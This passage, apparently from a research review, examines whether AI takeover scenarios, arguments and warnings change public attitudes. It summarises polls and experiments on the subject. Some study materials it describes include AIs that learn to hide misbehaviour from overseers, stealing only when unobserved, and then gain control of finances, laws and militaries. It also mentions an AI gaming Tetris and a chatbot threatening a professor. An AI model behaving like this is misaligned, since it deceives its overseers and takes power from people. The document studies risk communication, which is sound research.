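The figures of 0.54 and 0.67 are large for a seven-minute task, but they come from people writing the story themselves with a program that knows their circumstances, which a book or video cannot offer. The satellite vignette is a better comparison for AI 2027 because experts wrote it in advance and everyone read the same text. It made the danger feel about half an SD closer than unrelated writing did, but it moved policy attitudes by only about 0.13 SD. The 0.13 figure is rough because the vignette group read while the comparison group wrote.

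Participants reported how easily they could imagine the effects of an attack and how relevant the issue felt, but not how likely they thought an attack was.

Absorption also mattered less than transportation theory suggests. When Ashkinaze and colleagues analyzed both experiments together, the change in attitudes was associated mostly with closeness, and absorption without closeness explained almost none of it. They measured all three at the same time, so the order of cause and effect is an assumption. Still, a writer might do better to describe the reader's own town without power than to add suspense.

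The two topics also differed in how much people had already made up their minds. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security in the preceding two years, and political ideology explained more of the variation in attitudes toward it. Writing the story moved attitudes by 0.32 SD compared with the vignette among people who knew little about science funding, but had close to no effect among the others. Ashkinaze and colleagues did not manipulate how settled opinions were, so other differences between the experiments could explain the results. If the pattern holds for AI, a takeover scenario will change attitudes most among people who have hardly thought about the subject. Critics who have studied the risk and ask for a mechanism would be among the hardest to persuade with a scenario.

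In participants' comments, the 14-month wait was the second most common reason for calling the science-funding story effective, and also the second most common reason for calling it ineffective. Some found that it made the consequences real, while others thought no cancer patient would wait that long. In the satellite experiment, 29 of 78 substantive complaints were about implausibility, and one participant called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Yet that experiment had the larger effect on attitudes, so a scenario can evidently strike part of its audience as exaggerated and still shift average attitudes.

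About one in six complaints about the satellite story were that it lacked a mechanism, describing a ruined day without explaining how an attack caused it or how better policy could prevent it. Focusing on events close to the reader's life can leave too little room for causal steps. A takeover story about one family's last week could draw the same complaint if it left out how the AI gained control and what a law could have done about it.

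### Letters from 2050

*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) compared stories with a factual report of the same events. The participants were American parents with a child aged 15 or under. One group read a formal document on two possible worlds in 2050, one in which society acts on climate change and one in which it does little. A second group read about both worlds in letters that a language model had written in the voice of a stranger living in 2050. For a third group, the letters appeared to come from the parent's own child, now grown up.

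The letters had no statistically significant effect on either outcome the researchers had named in advance. On a seven-point scale of support for a package of climate policies, readers of the stranger's letters scored 0.01 points lower than readers of the report, and readers of the child's letters scored 0.05 points lower. The margins of error allow for a gain of at most about 0.2 points. Participants could also give a 50-cent bonus to a charity that plants trees. The share who gave was 3 or 4 percentage points higher among readers of the letters, but this difference was not significant. The letters did make parents feel more empathy for people living in 2050, by more than half a point on average.

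In an unplanned analysis, parents who read the letters rated the good future as less likely than parents who read the report did, by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale for the stranger's letters and 0.30 for the child's. Their ratings of how likely the bad future was did not differ significantly. Powdthavee and colleagues suggest that showing two contrasting futures in one message may make the better one seem unattainable. AI 2027 also has two endings, and if its readers react the same way, they could finish it thinking the more hopeful ending is less likely, without thinking the dark one is more likely.

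Of the 2,422 parents who passed the quality checks, the main analysis kept only the 1,654 who had opened the descriptions of both futures. The researchers had planned this exclusion, but it removed people after they had been randomly assigned to groups, so the groups may no longer be comparable. They were meant to be equal in size, but the analysis included 659 readers of the report, 515 of the stranger's letters and 480 of the child's. The parents who remained in the letter groups may have been more patient or more interested than those who remained in the report group.

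It is also unclear how absorbing the letters were, because the researchers did not use the transportation scale and readers did not rate the future as more vivid after a letter than after the report. The experiment is therefore better evidence about turning a report into a letter than about the effects of a gripping story. For takeover scenarios, it suggests that adding a narrator and some feeling to an existing list of events may not increase policy support. The report was already concrete, so the experiment did not compare a list of events with an abstract argument.

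### The Day After

Reading a novel or watching a film takes much longer than any of these tasks. The closest historical case to a takeover film is *The Day After*, a television movie about a nuclear attack on the United States. ABC broadcast it on November 20, 1983, to about 100 million people, according to *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012). Like a takeover scenario, it showed a catastrophe that had never happened in the viewers' own country.

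Researchers who surveyed people before and after the broadcast found that the film had substantial effects. News reports of opinion polls had suggested that it changed little, but those polls mostly asked about government policy, while the researchers asked about much more. After the film, people thought about nuclear war more, and their estimates of its probability, their feelings about it and their intentions to take part in antinuclear activity had changed too. Their reactions seemed depressive, and the film also affected whether they felt able to do anything about the danger. A campaign that wants people to call their legislators has a problem if it leaves them afraid without a sense of what to do.

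Many of these changes also appeared in people who had not watched. The researchers concluded that the widely publicized controversy around the film had contributed to its impact. Physics World's *The Day After 35 years later* recounts that viewers who stayed after the film saw a panel discussion with Henry Kissinger, Robert McNamara, Carl Sagan and Elie Wiesel. Around the same time, the United States began deploying new nuclear missiles in West Germany. A survey before and after the broadcast cannot separate the effect of the story from the effects of the panel, the press coverage and the missiles. Surveys about an AI takeover film that became a national event would have the same problem.

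The film also had an easier task than a takeover story would. Its viewers knew that the missiles existed and that a single bomb could destroy a city, so it only had to show what an attack would be like. A film about AI takeover would first have to persuade viewers that a machine could take over.

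## Tests of arguments and warnings about AI catastrophe

Researchers and campaigners have tested short arguments, headlines, articles, videos and a public lecture about AI catastrophe. Few of these messages describe the steps of a takeover, so their effects provide a rough baseline for judging whether concrete scenarios are more persuasive.

### Ten arguments and one about music

In 2024 AI Impacts asked Americans how likely very advanced AI was to drive humanity to extinction or leave it "substantially disempowered". Each person then read one short argument, rated from 1 to 5 how compelling it was, and answered the first question again. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* describes four such polls with about 570 people in total, including 500 in the main one.

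Ten of the eleven texts were abstract arguments, which AI Impacts also published in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. One is roughly that humans dominate other animals because they think and coordinate better, and AI will dominate humans because it will in effect be a species with superior abilities. It leaves out how AI would do so.

In the main poll, 20 percent of people (about 100) raised their estimate, 15 percent (about 75) lowered it, and 65 percent gave the same answer. Estimates averaged 24 percent, with a median of 11, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. If everyone who changed their answer had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7 times in 100. The arguments may have had a small effect, but the poll is weak evidence for it. AI Impacts itself calls the project a "small and scrappy poll", done without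 careful analysis or error checking.

The eleventh text served as a control. AI Impacts introduced it like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It ranked third from last at raising estimates, ahead of two of the real arguments. Readers also rated it the third most compelling, perhaps because they found it convincing as an argument about music.

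Such ratings are therefore a poor measure of persuasion. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then lowered their estimate from 26 percent to 0.

The three arguments that raised estimates most were about normal human processes getting out of control. In one, AI gives some people the power to create a future that most others would find catastrophic. In another, AI speeds up the invention of dangerous technologies and puts them in more hands. The third is that events could move too fast for people to make meaningful choices. The next most effective arguments presented AI as a rival species, an agent with its own goals or a superior decision-maker.

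This ranking is only weak evidence that a scenario about people misusing AI would persuade more readers than one in which AI turns against them. Each argument had only about 45 readers in the main poll, of whom perhaps 16 changed their answer, so a few different responses could reorder the list. The arguments also differed in much more than who or what caused the harm. And the question covered any disempowerment that AI causes, so a person who fears a dictator with powerful AI could raise their estimate without believing that AI systems themselves would seize control.

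The argument from expert opinion did worst of all, which surprised AI Impacts because advocates cite experts so often. A reader of the AI Impacts post suggested that the argument's wording may explain the result. In the published list, the argument gives 0.4 to 5 percent as examples of what the median expert in various groups believes, so someone who starts at 24 percent learns that experts are less worried than she is. If this is right, the same figures could raise the estimate of someone who starts at 0.1 percent.

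### Counterarguments and answer formats

In its first poll, of 40 people, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. Twenty-one people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. A split as uneven as 21 to 7 would occur by chance about once in 80 times. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in the second and fourth polls, estimates rose on average. However, these were separate polls, and the first was small, so something else may have differed between them. The drop in the first poll is also not backlash in the strict sense, because every participant read an argument.

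Some of the counterarguments on the published list are only one sentence long. For example, AI Impacts answers the argument that superior intelligence leads to dominance by observing that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not clearly dominated them. Other counterarguments describe ways things could go well, such as people tracking which AI systems are trustworthy and making those systems compete for users. Support theory predicts that reminding readers of such possibilities will lower the probability they assign to catastrophe.

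A reader of the post proposed following each counterargument with a reply. The Harvard event in the study by Kestin and Soares had a similar format. Kestin asked, for instance, whether language models might be easier to align with human values because they learn from human data, and Soares could answer immediately. The audience's average estimate rose, but the replies may not be the reason, because this audience was very different from AI Impacts' respondents.

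Most people who come across a takeover scenario also hear from its critics. Buterin wrote a detailed rebuttal to AI 2027, and journalists usually quote a skeptic. An experiment that shows participants only the scenario may therefore overestimate the scenario's effect in public debate.

The answer format also affected how often estimates changed. AI Impacts had people type a number, move a slider or press a button for a range such as 5 to 25 percent. Estimates changed much more often with the slider, in both directions, probably because people who do not remember their first answer have trouble selecting the same number twice. Some apparent changes of mind were probably due to this imprecision.

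Before reading anything, people gave substantially lower estimates when they answered with buttons. Nathan Young, who wrote the arguments with AI Impacts, thinks the buttons for "under 1 percent" and "1 to 5 percent" made low answers seem more acceptable. At Harvard, only one of the seven answer ranges was below 5 percent. This may partly explain why the audience's median estimate before the talk was around 50 percent, while the median among AI researchers, who could enter any number, had been 5 percent. Kestin and Soares mention the answer format as one of several possible causes of the gap.

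### Headlines and longer warnings

The largest randomized tests of warnings about AI catastrophe used only headlines and opening lines. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and preregistered their hypotheses. Some participants read five items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's present harms, such as biased decisions and misinformation, or about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the New York Times so that they would sound alike.

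People who read about existential risk rated AI as more capable of causing such a catastrophe than the control group did. On a five-point scale, the difference was 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Answers on such scales often have a standard deviation of 1 to 1.2 points, so these effects would be about 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the difference was 0.31 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests some results will look significant by chance.

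It is unclear whether the existential headlines made people think a catastrophe more probable. Participants rated how likely it was that AI would "cause or be capable of causing" the harm, and a person can think AI capable of killing everyone without expecting it to happen. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this problem after the first experiment and then asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. But they describe effects on likelihood only for present harms.

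The experiments mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, and they found no consistent sign that it does. In the second experiment, readers of existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result just short of significance after correction. In the third, they rated it 0.11 points higher. Participants considered present harms more likely than existential ones regardless of what they had read.

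According to *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, the University of Zurich's press release on the experiments, respondents distinguish "between abstract scenarios and specific tangible problems". This does not show that concrete messages cause more worry, because Hoes and Gilardi did not vary how concretely their headlines described the same danger. Job losses and biased decisions also differ from extinction in other ways, since they are real, familiar and much smaller in scale.

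People may react more strongly when they read more than headlines. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 97 Americans to read a "Doomsday" packet, with excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms. One excerpt said that AI capabilities "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". Another 718 people were assigned neutral explanations of language models or of the systems that recommend products and videos. Participants had to pass a comprehension test, and they answered questions before and after reading, such as whether humans may become unable to switch off advanced AI. The Doomsday packet substantially changed its readers' views.

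Hou and colleagues included that packet mainly to check that a single reading session could change people's answers at all. They were more interested in testing anthropomorphic language, which describes machines as if they were human. Half of the people given a neutral explanation read a version with phrases such as "how they think", and the others read versions that referred to mechanisms instead. The wording made little or no difference to their views. Writers of takeover scenarios constantly describe what an AI wants, believes and decides, and critics often object to that vocabulary. The experiment suggests that such words have little effect by themselves in one sitting, though they might have more in a story about an AI's plans than in a neutral explanation.

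The experiment with the Doomsday packet cannot show which part of a warning changes readers' views. The packet mixed catastrophic risks with other harms to society, and because the researchers did not edit the articles, it also differed from the neutral texts in tone and subject. Still, the experiment is randomized evidence that a warning can change how attentive readers view AI, even without a story.

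### News articles and videos

The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of existential risks, tested the effect of real media items. Georgiadis's *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public* reports ten surveys of 50 people each. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, both before and after watching a video or reading an article. The average estimate rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent.

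Videos raised the estimate by 4.8 points more than articles did. Fame may have mattered more than format, because the videos included one of Elon Musk and one by the YouTube star PewDiePie.

In April 2023 the organization tested seven more items, again with 50 Americans per item. The Observatory's follow-up study also measured concern, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Item | Average rise in perceived likelihood (percentage points) | Average rise in concern (0–10 scale) |
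|---|---|---|
| Time, essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 11 | 1.3 |
| CNN, Stuart Russell on pausing AI experiments | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC, Gary Marcus on a six-month pause | 9 | 1.3 |
| The Economist, on stopping AI from going rogue | about 8 | 1.5 |
| Fox News, video | about 8 | 0.7 |
| Time, article by Barten and Yampolskiy | about 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News, article | about 4 | 0.9 |

Items that raised perceived likelihood more did not always raise concern more. Yudkowsky's essay, which called for shutting AI development down, raised perceived likelihood by almost three times as much as the other Time article, but the two raised concern equally. The Fox News video raised perceived likelihood about as much as the item from The Economist but raised concern only half as much. With 50 people per item, some of these differences are probably due to chance. The Observatory noted that a few very high answers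 may have raised the averages for CNN and Fox News.

The Observatory argues that trusted outlets have more influence. More than 80 percent of participants expressed some trust in The Economist, CNN, CNBC or Time, compared with roughly 58 percent for Fox News. Trust may well matter, but it cannot explain the gap between two articles from the same magazine. Testing the effect of trust would require showing people the same text under different logos, which the study did not do.

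None of these surveys had a control group, and participants could guess what the researchers hoped to hear. The awareness measure is especially vulnerable to such guessing. Participants listed three events that might cause human extinction, before and after the item, and the Observatory counted them as more aware if AI appeared or moved up the list. The share who became more aware averaged 40 percent in the first study. The Observatory grouped people whose answers went down with those whose answers stayed the same, so readers cannot tell from these shares whether an item had the opposite effect on anyone.

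The average rise of 6.8 points is about five times as large as the one in the AI Impacts poll. A video or article contains more material than a short argument, and it often features a famous person or comes from a trusted source. The questions also differed, since the Observatory asked only about extinction within 100 years. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap is due to the messages themselves.

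Public awareness of AI extinction risk has also grown since then. In December 2022, 6.9 percent of the Observatory's participants named AI among their three causes of extinction before seeing any item. By April 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, 12.3 percent did. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, the Observatory's later survey of 300 people, found that the share had about doubled again. Many participants in the early tests may have been hearing the case for the first time, and a campaign today will reach fewer people who are new to it.

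### Newcomers and experts at Harvard

At the Harvard event, the people who knew least about existential risk from AI changed their estimates most. Kestin and Soares asked people how much they had heard or read about it before that day. One person had heard nothing, and the others fell into four groups.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
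|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The groups began with similar estimates, so the newcomers did not simply have more room to rise. Perhaps the arguments were new to them, while the others had already taken them into account. That would fit the experiments on science funding and satellite security, where stories had more influence when opinions were less settled. But Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, when people Soares had just persuaded might have underestimated how much they had known before.

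The fall among experts comes from two people. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts could make more of the objections Kestin raised, such as the one about language models, but they call the result tentative.

The median rose from 50 to 70 percent, which overstates the change, because the person in the middle of the distribution moved only from the range of 40 to 60 percent into the next one up. 61 percent of people stayed in the same range, while 29 people moved up and 6 moved down. The smaller rise in the average describes the whole audience better. Attendees also became more confident in their estimates, especially those who had known only a little.

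Soares was the speaker and co-wrote both the book under discussion and the study. The anonymous polling limits how much this could have influenced individual answers. Possible publication bias is a greater problem, because nobody knows how many other speakers surveyed their audiences, found no change and published nothing. The study also had no control group, and its audience was self-selected, so the results cannot show how skeptics would have reacted.

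### Audiences who already know the subject

If unfamiliarity makes people easier to persuade, specialists should be the hardest to persuade. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Of the 22 well-informed participants, eleven were AI experts who were concerned about AI. The other eleven were skeptics, mostly superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. Over eight weeks in 2023 they read, wrote forecasts and talked online. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, far more time than any campaign could get from its audience.

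At the start, the median concerned participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25 percent, and the median skeptic put it at 0.10 percent. By the end, the figures were 20 percent and 0.12 percent. The discussions contributed little to even that small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after the release of the language model GPT-4.

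Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to be the explanation. But the institute had recruited people because they disagreed strongly, which selects for those least likely to change their minds. Twenty-two people are also too few to represent experts or forecasters in general.

The reasons for the disagreement are more useful to a scenario writer than the numbers. Participants disagreed partly about whether killing every human would remain difficult even for an advanced AI, and a concrete scenario could address that directly by describing the mechanism. But the skeptics also tended to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps, and a takeover scenario has even more steps than most arguments. They also assumed that the world usually changes slowly, whereas in AI 2027 humanity goes from early AI assistants to extinction in about five years.

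The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. The median skeptic gave a 30 percent chance that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the median concerned participant gave 40 percent. Such skeptics might therefore be less resistant to a scenario with a slower takeover or a less complete disaster, though the institute did not test one.

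Machine-learning researchers have shown a similar dislike of speculation. In *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) asked roughly 28 researchers who had published at leading conferences to read or watch eight introductions to AI safety and rate how much they liked, agreed with and learned from them. The researchers preferred technical pieces by people from their own field. They most liked "More is Different for AI", a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, and least liked a talk on "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI" by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. They commonly complained that the materials were too philosophical or speculative, dwelt on fears and offered too little empirical evidence.

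Gates and Burns did not ask whether the materials changed anyone's beliefs. A reader noted in a comment on the study that Steinhardt's posts make no explicit claim about existential risk. Researchers may have liked them best because there was less to disagree with. The participants all went through the eight items in the same order, so early pieces could have influenced the ratings of later ones. One of the most popular items was a talk by Gates, who co-ran the study.

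Field (2025) came closer to comparing an abstract argument with a scenario in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, and randomly assigned each of them one of four readings. The first was an essay by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, summarizing the worry that AI systems will not share human goals. The second was an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which Field chose as a vivid and emotional scenario set in the near future. The third was an older warning by Bill Joy, mainly about other technologies. The fourth was the baseline, a WIRED article that does not mention existential risk.

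Before and after reading, the experts rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly." Concern rose slightly overall, but Field found no significant effect from any reading, and the vivid scenario did no better than the WIRED article. He takes this to suggest that experts hold firm worldviews that a short text does not shift.

The sample is too small to support that conclusion. Only 87 people completed the part after the reading, or about 22 per text. Groups of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.85 SD or more, roughly three times the effect of the headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. A scenario could have been considerably better or worse than Russell's essay without Field detecting it. The texts also came from different writers and made different points, and he did not ask participants to estimate how likely a catastrophe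 is.

The experts found Russell's essay the most plausible and convincing of the readings. Field reports that they generally responded better to pieces backed by an expert's authority than to alarming scenarios or media articles. When he asked what was implausible about the reading, one participant said there was "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another objected to predicting the future by extending a line on a graph.

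## Tests of stories and concrete examples about AI

No study seems to have directly tested a takeover scenario against a matching abstract argument, even for AI 2027 or the videos based on it.

80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, runs the YouTube channel AI in Context, which made one of those videos. *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* explains that the team chose AI 2027 for the channel's first long video because it wanted a story that would hold the attention of viewers who did not yet know or trust the channel. The team thought a video on why AI might pose an existential risk would depend more on viewers' existing trust. This is plausible if viewers absorbed in a story argue with it less, but it remains a conjecture, even though the video has drawn more than a million views.

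The closest thing to a direct test is a small pilot study in which some people read a story of gradual takeover and others read an abstract argument. A second pilot compared reading a crisis scenario with reading nothing. A much larger experiment varied whether an account of AI harm had an individual victim. Less relevant experiments changed only a date, a few words or the order of some questions.

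### A takeover story and an abstract text

Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, found that friends and relatives often dismissed catastrophic risks as science fiction. He suspected they did so because they did not understand the risks, rather than because they disagreed about them. In *Effective AI Outreach*, he reports a pilot study in which 100 people in the United States each read one of four texts.

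The abstract text explained that AI systems pursue their goals literally, and that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to gather resources and resist shutdown. The takeover story described how this could lead to AIs taking power over the years. AI companies train away the misbehavior they notice, but some systems learn only to avoid getting caught. An AI that once stole money whenever it could now steals only when nobody will find out. Companies and governments see fewer incidents and hand over more work, until AIs manage finances, propose laws and run military strategy. By then the AIs have essentially all the power, and any company or country that returned to human control would fall behind its rivals.

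Another text was an analogy Wilson based on an example by Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk. In it, an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, but cannot tell honest applicants from flatterers and schemers. The last text reported that many experts are worried.

After reading, people said how the text had affected their concern about catastrophic risks and their support for federal regulation. Wilson scored "less" as −1, "no change" as 0, "slightly more" as 1, "moderately more" as 2 and "much more" as 3.

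| Text | Average time (minutes:seconds) | Change in concern | Change in support for regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual takeover story | 4:11 | 1.88 | 2.04 |
| Experts are worried | 1:37 | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| Eight-year-old's company | 3:11 | 1.36 | 1.60 |
| Literal goals (abstract argument) | 3:05 | 1.24 | 1.60 |

The story ranked first on both outcomes, ahead of the abstract argument by about 0.6 SD for concern and 0.4 SD for regulation. If those figures were accurate, choosing a story over an argument would make more difference than reading Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about existential risk did.

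But with groups this small, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 SD. If the four texts had the same effect, differences as large as those observed would still occur by chance about 18% of the time for concern and 40% of the time for support for regulation. The story's lead over the abstract argument in concern, tested alone, just reaches the usual threshold for significance. However, it is the largest of six differences between pairs of texts, and Wilson chose it after seeing the results. When he corrected for the number of comparisons, no pair differed significantly.

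The story also differed from the argument in more than its causal steps. It took about a minute longer to read, and it dealt with competition between companies and political debates about safety, which could lead readers to think about regulation even without a plot. Only one of the story's readers reported no increase in support for regulation, compared with six or seven readers of each of the other texts. The abstract argument contained some concrete incidents, including an AI that paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing and a Microsoft chatbot that threatened a philosophy professor.

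The story of the eight-year-old's company is easy to picture, but it does not explain how an AI would gain power. It raised concern barely more than the abstract argument did. If a larger study found the same result, that would suggest readers respond more to an explanation of how AI could take over than to vivid imagery.

Wilson had found in conversation that the argument about goals worked well on people who asked why a machine would become malicious. But in his study, it raised concern the least. In conversation he could save the argument for people who had that objection, whereas his participants read it whatever their doubts.

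Wilson asked people how their concern had changed, which probably exaggerates how persuasive all four texts were. People who enjoy a text or want to be helpful may say it influenced them when their views have barely changed. Wilson also offered three answers for an increase and only one for a decrease. Overall, 79 percent of people said they had become more concerned and 2 percent said less. The split was much more even when AI Impacts compared estimates of the risk from before and after an argument, though it measured perceived likelihood, not concern.

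This bias would affect every text, so it does not by itself explain why the story came first. It could explain that if people notice a story's influence more readily than an argument's, or give a moving text too much credit.

Wilson concludes that the texts had a moderate impact on concern, citing a Cohen's f of 0.228. This statistic measures how much the averages for the four texts differ. It would have been zero if every text had frightened its readers equally, so it cannot support the conclusion that reading the texts changed people's concern.

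The sample also has problems. Wilson reports 20 readers per text, but his percentages imply 25. The extra five are evidently the friends and relatives he first tried each survey on, and they may have wanted to please him. He describes the assignment as random but used a separate survey form for each text. If people joined whichever form was open, the groups may have differed from the start. Wilson has since turned to in-person workshops, and told a reader that he had no plans for a follow-up study.

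The AI experts in Field's study, by contrast, found an abstract essay more convincing than a scenario. Stories may work better on the general public than on specialists, but both studies had so few readers per text that chance could also have produced both results.

### A crisis between the United States and China

A researcher studying conflict in AI arms races tested a scenario on 42 people from a Telegram channel for readers of LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a common topic. About half of them, chosen at random, first imagined being president of the United States. In the scenario, advisers say that a Chinese AI has begun to improve itself rapidly and that China will soon give it control of many systems, including its military. They unanimously recommend an immediate military strike. Of those participants, 38 percent, or about eight people, authorized it.

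Everyone then estimated the chance of four kinds of cooperation between the two countries in the next 100 years.

| Event | No scenario | After the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| An agreement not to use AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons | 39% | 48% |
| Mutual inspections of AI laboratories and data centers | 23% | 28% |
| A robust joint pause in AI development | 13% | 19% |
| Most AI research moved into a jointly monitored international project | 13% | 20% |

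All four estimates were higher after the scenario, and a combined test gave a p-value of 0.04. But the four answers come from the same 42 people, and someone who is hopeful about inspections is probably also hopeful about a pause. If the test treated the answers as independent, the p-value is too low.

Participants imagined a crisis, but the estimates that rose were for agreements that did not appear in it. They may have reasoned that such a scare would push the two governments to negotiate. Deciding on a strike may also have made them think more about alternatives to war. The parents who read letters from 2050, by contrast, rated the good future as less likely than readers of a factual report did. A frightening scenario might therefore make remedies seem more or less likely, perhaps depending on whether readers can imagine someone acting in time.

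The researcher did not ask how likely an AI catastrophe was, so the experiment doesn't show whether the crisis made one seem more likely. The comparison group read nothing, so the experiment also can't rule out that a short, abstract warning about an arms race would have had the same effect. The participants were unusual too, since most LessWrong readers have already come across many such scenarios.

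### An individual victim or a statistic

For her honours thesis, Tabi Ward led a much larger experiment testing whether people worry more about AI when they read about one victim than when they read statistics. In the study, *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* (Ward and colleagues, 2024), 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a short text about a risk such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or AI-designed chemical weapons. For each risk, one version told the story of an individual victim, and the other used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. The researchers drafted the texts with ChatGPT and edited them to be similar in length and tone.

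People rated their concern before and after reading. Concern rose after every version and was slightly higher after the stories about a victim, by 0.06 points on the rating scale (p = 0.016). In a sample of this size, that corresponds to at most about 0.11 SD, with a confidence interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.2. An average reader of a victim story would be more worried than about 54 percent of those who read the statistics.

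Both versions described a specific harm, so the 0.11 SD is the effect of adding an individual victim to a message that is already fairly concrete. The experiment did not test an abstract version, such as an argument that powerful technologies tend to escape their makers' control, which might have done better or worse than either. It also did not vary the steps by which an AI causes the harm.

Participants rated the stories about a victim as more vivid. In a statistical analysis, vividness accounted for about two thirds of the difference in concern, while the feeling of having control over the risk accounted for almost none. The researchers measured vividness but did not vary it separately, so people who were more worried may have remembered the story as more vivid.

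The most compelling story was about a victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. It was the only hypothetical story; the others came from news reports. This is encouraging for writers of takeover scenarios because it suggests that a hypothetical story can compete with real cases. But readers may have reacted to the novelty of the weapon or the severity of the harm, since a nerve agent kills people, while a biased facial recognition system may lead to a wrongful arrest. They might also have found the story more compelling if it had been true.

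A takeover scenario could include an individual victim, but the danger it describes would threaten billions of people. Ward and colleagues think this makes existential risks harder to communicate, because their victims so far exist only as numbers. A writer can follow one family through the catastrophe, as *The Day After* followed ordinary people in Kansas. Readers might then worry more about that family without thinking the catastrophe any more likely. The experiment measured only concern, not judgments of likelihood.

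The post also suggests replacing a well-known thought experiment, in which someone asks an AI to copy a strawberry down to the cells, with a scenario that is easier to imagine. In it, AI systems do human work, earn money and rent more computers, until there are billions of them. This scenario may well cause more worry, but it has no individual victim, and it adds causal steps, whose effect the experiment did not test. One reader objected that the strawberry example was meant to illustrate a technical problem, not to frighten anyone. Another doubted that the findings apply to extinction, since very specific accounts of it seemed to backfire.

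### Giving the danger a date

AI 2027 gives dates for most of its events. Anil Menon and a colleague, Zhang, tested whether an earlier date makes people more alarmed about a different danger, losing jobs to AI. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, they ran a survey in March 2024 with randomly assigned groups, three of which read short texts giving different dates for the arrival of job-threatening AI. People who read that it was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than people who read that it was far off.

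Menon and Zhang conclude that Americans' beliefs about automation are stubborn. Participants may also have doubted that human-level AI would arrive within a few years, perhaps because they had heard many confident predictions about technology. AI 2027 tries to overcome that doubt by explaining how each development leads to the next. The survey is therefore evidence against relying on an early date alone, but weaker evidence about whether a dated sequence of events persuades people.

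A date also does not connect the danger to the reader's own life. Ashkinaze and colleagues found much larger effects when people wrote about a danger disrupting their own day. In an exploratory analysis, the gain in closeness came mainly from fewer people feeling that the issue had very little to do with them. This gain also appeared among people with unfavorable views of AI.

### Killer robots and science fiction

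Calling weapons "killer robots" or "lethal robots" made almost no difference to how 1,000 Americans answered a survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, who reports the results on the blog Duck of Minerva. Critics often suspect that warnings about AI get their force from films. Campaigners against autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, have faced the same accusation because they call them "killer robots". In one of Carpenter's questions, half the respondents read dry military language about weapons and half read about "lethal robots". In another, half read "autonomous weapons" and half read "killer robots". The differences in their answers were within the survey's margin of error.

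Most Americans already opposed such weapons, so a frightening name had less room to increase opposition. Still, Hou and colleagues similarly found that describing AI in human terms had little effect. A few dramatic words seem to have less effect than a story.

Carpenter and Kevin Young later examined the influence of films more closely in an experiment they summarize for Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which films and series they had seen from a list of popular titles, including several with killer robots. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, and half answered afterward. If films shape opinion whenever people think of them, the first group should have been more opposed to autonomous weapons, but on average it was not. With 500 people per group, the experiment could have missed effects smaller than about 0.18 SD, but a strong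 effect on the general public is unlikely.

People who had seen a lot of science fiction opposed autonomous weapons more, especially if they were asked about films first. The order of the questions was random, so the reminder of films probably had some influence on these fans. The link between watching films and opposing the weapons is harder to interpret, because people who are uneasy about technology may choose such films. The effect of question order also appeared only among the most devoted viewers, a small group in which chance differences are common.

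When asked to explain their views in their own words, few people mentioned science fiction. They gave moral, tactical and other reasons for not letting a machine decide to kill. Young and Carpenter take this as evidence that people oppose autonomous weapons mainly because of legitimate worries. But people don't always know where their worries come from, and someone who first thought about such machines while watching *Terminator* may no longer connect their worries with the film.

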